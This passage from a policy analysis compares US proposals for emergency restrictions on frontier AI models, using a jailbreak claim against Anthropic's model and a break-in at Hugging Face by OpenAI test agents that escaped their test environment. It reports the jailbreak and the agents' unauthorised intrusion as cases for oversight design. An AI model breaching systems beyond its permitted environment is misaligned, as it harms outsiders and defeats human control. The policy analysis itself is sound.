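- A narrow jailbreak could require a patch and monitoring.
- A moderate increase in what malicious users could do might lead to narrower access and better records of use.
- A dangerous capability with safeguards that users could get around would justify temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

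Suppose the agency receives 200 claims a year, of which two are serious. Its quick check catches both but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 198, or about 10. Only two of the roughly 12 flagged claims are serious. If the agency shut down a model after every flag, it would usually be wrong, so a temporary limit on one capability makes more sense as a first response.

Rasser is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and was an executive at two AI startups. His plan would place new burdens on large developers, though these companies could afford a mandatory review more easily than a new competitor could. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, less than half of BIS's fiscal 2024 budget.

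The Center for American Progress has a shorter list of demands. It would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. The center is close to the Democratic Party and deeply distrusts President Trump, but it would apply these limits to every president. It warns that an administration could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuse access to the Democratic National Committee. Its most useful suggestion is to apply the limits no matter which law an official uses, so they would cover export letters as well as any new emergency power.

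Amodei has called for a power to block deployment, with protection against favoritism. Anthropic has an interest in that protection, since the June order applied to none of its competitors. It might also gain from formal rules that newer companies would find harder to meet. But the principle is sound, and Congress could apply it by requiring officials to run the same test on comparable models before restricting one company's model for long.

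| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | The agency | President |
| What triggers an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A credible, acute threat | Not specified |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Secretary, at a hearing he controls | Not specified | Government | Not specified |
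| When it ends | Within 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No set date | When the agency misses a deadline or lifts it | Temporary, but no period given |
| Does the June jailbreak claim qualify? | Doubtful, but the secretary could act provisionally | No | Yes, for a 72-hour check | Depends on the trigger |
| Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? | Arguably | Probably not | Probably, for a 72-hour check | Depends on the trigger |
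| Could Commerce still send an export letter? | Yes, on other grounds | Yes | Yes, unless Congress forbids it | Yes, with the same limits |

### The June jailbreak claim

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 posed a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The NSA's fears about the model's hacking abilities might have supported that conclusion. Amazon's finding would have supported it only if the jailbreak unlocked those abilities, as Sacks claimed. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws.

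The bill does not make clear whether Anthropic could rely on its best evidence, that eight other models could write the same attack program. Help with a cyberweapon creates a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", so Anthropic could argue that its competitors already offered it. But the bill separately excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model like Fable), so the government could reply that other models do not count as public sources. Congress should settle this, because otherwise two equally dangerous models could each be treated as harmless because the other is available, or one company could lose its product over a capability that every competitor sells.

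The provisional order would have changed how the dispute was conducted more than how long it lasted. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", state what would end the order and identify a fix if one was possible. He could have restricted only Fable's answers about software security, and he would have had no reason to sort users by citizenship. Congress would have had a copy of the order and its preliminary basis by June 15. But the order could have lasted until July 27, almost a month longer than the actual controls, and until then no court could have reviewed whether the evidence supported it.

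Lutnick could probably also have ignored the new procedure and sent the same export letter. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause with the same limit. In his letter, Lutnick cited a different ground, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. An official who claimed a smaller or less urgent danger could therefore still use his older powers.

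Anthropic could still have argued that the clause applied. It covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it lets a developer sue if officials use another law. Sacks's public remarks about a cyberweapon would have been good evidence of the real reason for the action, but Anthropic would have had much less evidence against a more discreet administration.

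The clause would do even less about informal pressure, such as the request that delayed GPT-5.6, because it works by making improper restrictions unenforceable, and requests are already unenforceable.

The Kill Switch Act would not have authorized the June order. Amazon's researchers had made Fable reveal software flaws, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, escaped control or caused the damage the act requires. The act would not have protected Anthropic either, because it does not change export powers.

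Rasser's proposed agency would have handled the claim best. Jassy told Bessent about it on June 11, so a 72-hour check starting that day would have ended on June 14, the day before Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials. If the agency had found a narrow jailbreak, it could have applied Rasser's mildest remedy, which requires a patch and monitoring. Anthropic's new classifier was this kind of repair, but it came only after users had lost access.

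Rasser's schedule would be less suitable for an attack already under way, because his temporary order comes after the 72-hour check. Congress could let the agency's head restrict a dangerous capability during the check, and the restriction would end automatically unless the check supported it.

The Center for American Progress's plan would have forced the government to disclose the order and defend it in court. A congressional override would have helped little in a dispute that lasted 18 days, especially if President Trump could veto it.

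### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack began during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' hacking abilities and involved an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company did not trace the July 11–13 attack to its own agents until July 20.

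The Kill Switch Act as introduced probably would not apply to such an event, though it seems made for one. The act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI was running a test and had not released the model.

Supporters of an order could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and another company's live servers are not one. That is a good argument about red-teaming, but the whole event could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The department must update its definition of covered technology and might extend it to unreleased models. It has no similar duty to update the definition of a covered incident, so Congress should correct that definition itself.

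Lieu and his cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, appear to have written the bill before OpenAI disclosed its role. They introduced it two days after the disclosure, but the introduced text has a print date of July 13, eight days before the disclosure. The exception for tests probably reflects a reasonable wish not to punish companies for finding problems in a laboratory, but the break-in showed that a test can also harm outsiders.

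The FRONTIER Act is a better fit because it covers development and internal use. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without enough human oversight to stop it. Scale is harder to establish, because the agents did not kill anyone and nobody has shown that they came close to causing $1 billion in damage. Since the test is about risk, the commerce secretary could argue that similar agents might cause that much harm next time, but he would need evidence about what they could reach and how well OpenAI could contain them.

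No deadline would have helped while OpenAI did not know what had happened. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has facts that make the incident reasonably clear, and a verifier has 72 hours once it concludes that there is an imminent risk. If OpenAI learned on July 20, it would have had until July 23 to report an attack that had ended ten days earlier. An emergency order could then have stopped similar tests until OpenAI improved its containment, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

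Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add containment rules after the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill as introduced requires developers to plan for incidents and protect model weights from theft, but it has no specific rule on keeping a model inside its test environment. Such a rule would probably prevent more harm than another shutdown power, because it would apply before an attack began.

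Rasser's 30-day review might have missed the danger, since it comes before release and OpenAI was still testing the model. His 72-hour check could apply after the break-in, but Congress would have to specify that the agency could restrict internal use as well as public access. The Center for American Progress would leave the same question to whoever wrote the statute.

An export letter would be a poor substitute in this case. It could stop OpenAI from letting foreign employees work on the model, but American employees could continue the same test in the United States without exporting anything. Commerce's existing powers, which are most convenient when a model already has foreign users, are therefore least useful when a developer loses control of a model at home.

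### Separating the finding from the decision

On June 12, nobody outside the government could tell which facts Lutnick had accepted, who had checked them or why he thought they justified a worldwide restriction. Most of the proposals try to prevent this by having someone other than the decision-maker examine the facts. Rasser explains that officials may impose remedies the facts do not support if there is no credible evaluator, and that they resort to unsuitable tools if the evaluator has no legal authority.

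In the jailbreak case, the finding would cover whether the technique worked, what help it gave users and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. The decision would be whether that extra danger outweighed the benefits to everyone else who used Fable. Engineers can answer the factual questions without a mandate from voters, and a secretary can then rely on their answers to make the political choice.

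The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a decision that a public official should make. Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research but has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone kill 50 people. Testing can improve both estimates, but it cannot determine how many patients the model would have to save to justify the risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. Congress should ask verifiers to report the estimates and have a public official weigh them.

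#### When the evaluator answers to the decider

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who can revoke a verifier's license. A verifier that reported an inconvenient result would therefore have reason to worry about the secretary's reaction as well as the developer's. The bill limits the grounds for revocation and allows expert panels to advise on it, but those protections are modest because one of the listed grounds is obsolete methods, and an under secretary could always decide that a verifier's methods had become obsolete.

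According to Anthropic, CAISI viewed Fable's safeguards favorably, but this did not prevent the June order or end it quickly. That suggests an internal evaluator may achieve little.

After *Slaughter*, the fixed terms in Rasser's plan would probably give the agency's leaders little protection from a president, so the publication of findings matters more. His agency would both evaluate models and make decisions, which leaves independent outside evaluators as the main check on its judgment. The Kill Switch Act separates roles even less, since CISA's director would help determine that an incident had occurred, check that the developer had obeyed the order and handle the developer's petition against it.

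Congress could keep the evaluator outside the executive branch's decisions by making it a body that only investigates and reports. A small example is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed by more than two dozen House members. According to Lau and colleagues, it plans to examine the causes of serious AI incidents and inform Congress. The caucus could not replace CAISI because it has no testing laboratory or access to developers' models, but Commerce could not order it to withhold its findings.

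#### When the decider ignores the finding

The secretary could ignore a verifier's finding, whether favorable or unfavorable. If a verifier found that OpenAI's test agents might escape again, the FRONTIER Act would require it to warn the secretary within 72 hours but would not require him to respond. State attorneys general who had asked for such referrals would also receive the warning, but Congress would automatically be notified only of orders the secretary issued. If he did nothing, 20 state attorneys general might know about the danger while the congressional committees responsible for the law did not.

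The bill could require the secretary to accept or reject each referral in writing within five days and send his answer to Congress, with a classified section if necessary. He could still reject a good warning, but his signed decision would be on record before anyone knew whether it was a mistake.

Suppose the verifier finds that a jailbreak adds almost nothing to what other models can do, but the secretary orders a shutdown anyway. He might have intelligence that the verifier lacks, so a technical finding should not always bind him. But at the hearing he has to disclose only the information he "relied" on, which might not include an internal assessment that he read and rejected. The bill should require him to disclose contrary findings too, since the developer needs those most.

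Disclosure alone would not shorten a bad provisional order. Congress could also let a judge lift one after a few days if the government's own evaluator disagreed with the secretary and he had not explained why he rejected its finding. The judge would only have to decide whether the secretary had responded to the finding, not how dangerous the model was. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have asked in June whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak and what its researchers had concluded.

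These rules would work only if officials could not avoid them by using another law. The Center for American Progress has the better answer to that problem because its safeguards would apply whichever law officials used to impose the restriction. If Congress required officials to disclose their findings for every federal order that made a developer withdraw a frontier model, Lutnick could still send an "is informed" letter, but he would have to attach the same evidence.

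### Prospects in Congress

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by the end of November 2026. Both will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass that bill before the session ends.

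The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have begun to disagree about state laws. The bill grew out of a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping ban on state AI laws made it harmful overall. In the July bill, the sponsors limited the ban to transparency, audits and incident reporting (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

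Trahan now wants states to be able to keep stricter rules on those subjects. Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may proceed without him. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte hopes to pass a summer AI bill before the Democrats take over the House. It describes a bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The introduced FRONTIER Act has no such provision, so the description fits the June draft better. That funding would exceed the estimate that Rasser cites.

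Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for regulating frontier models but says divided government makes the outcome uncertain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so they will need many Republicans to pass any law that President Trump opposes. He has reason to oppose a law that limits his officials' use of export letters.

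Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Published accounts of the changes focus on state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors. They do not cover whether a developer would still have to wait for a final order before asking a court to examine the evidence.
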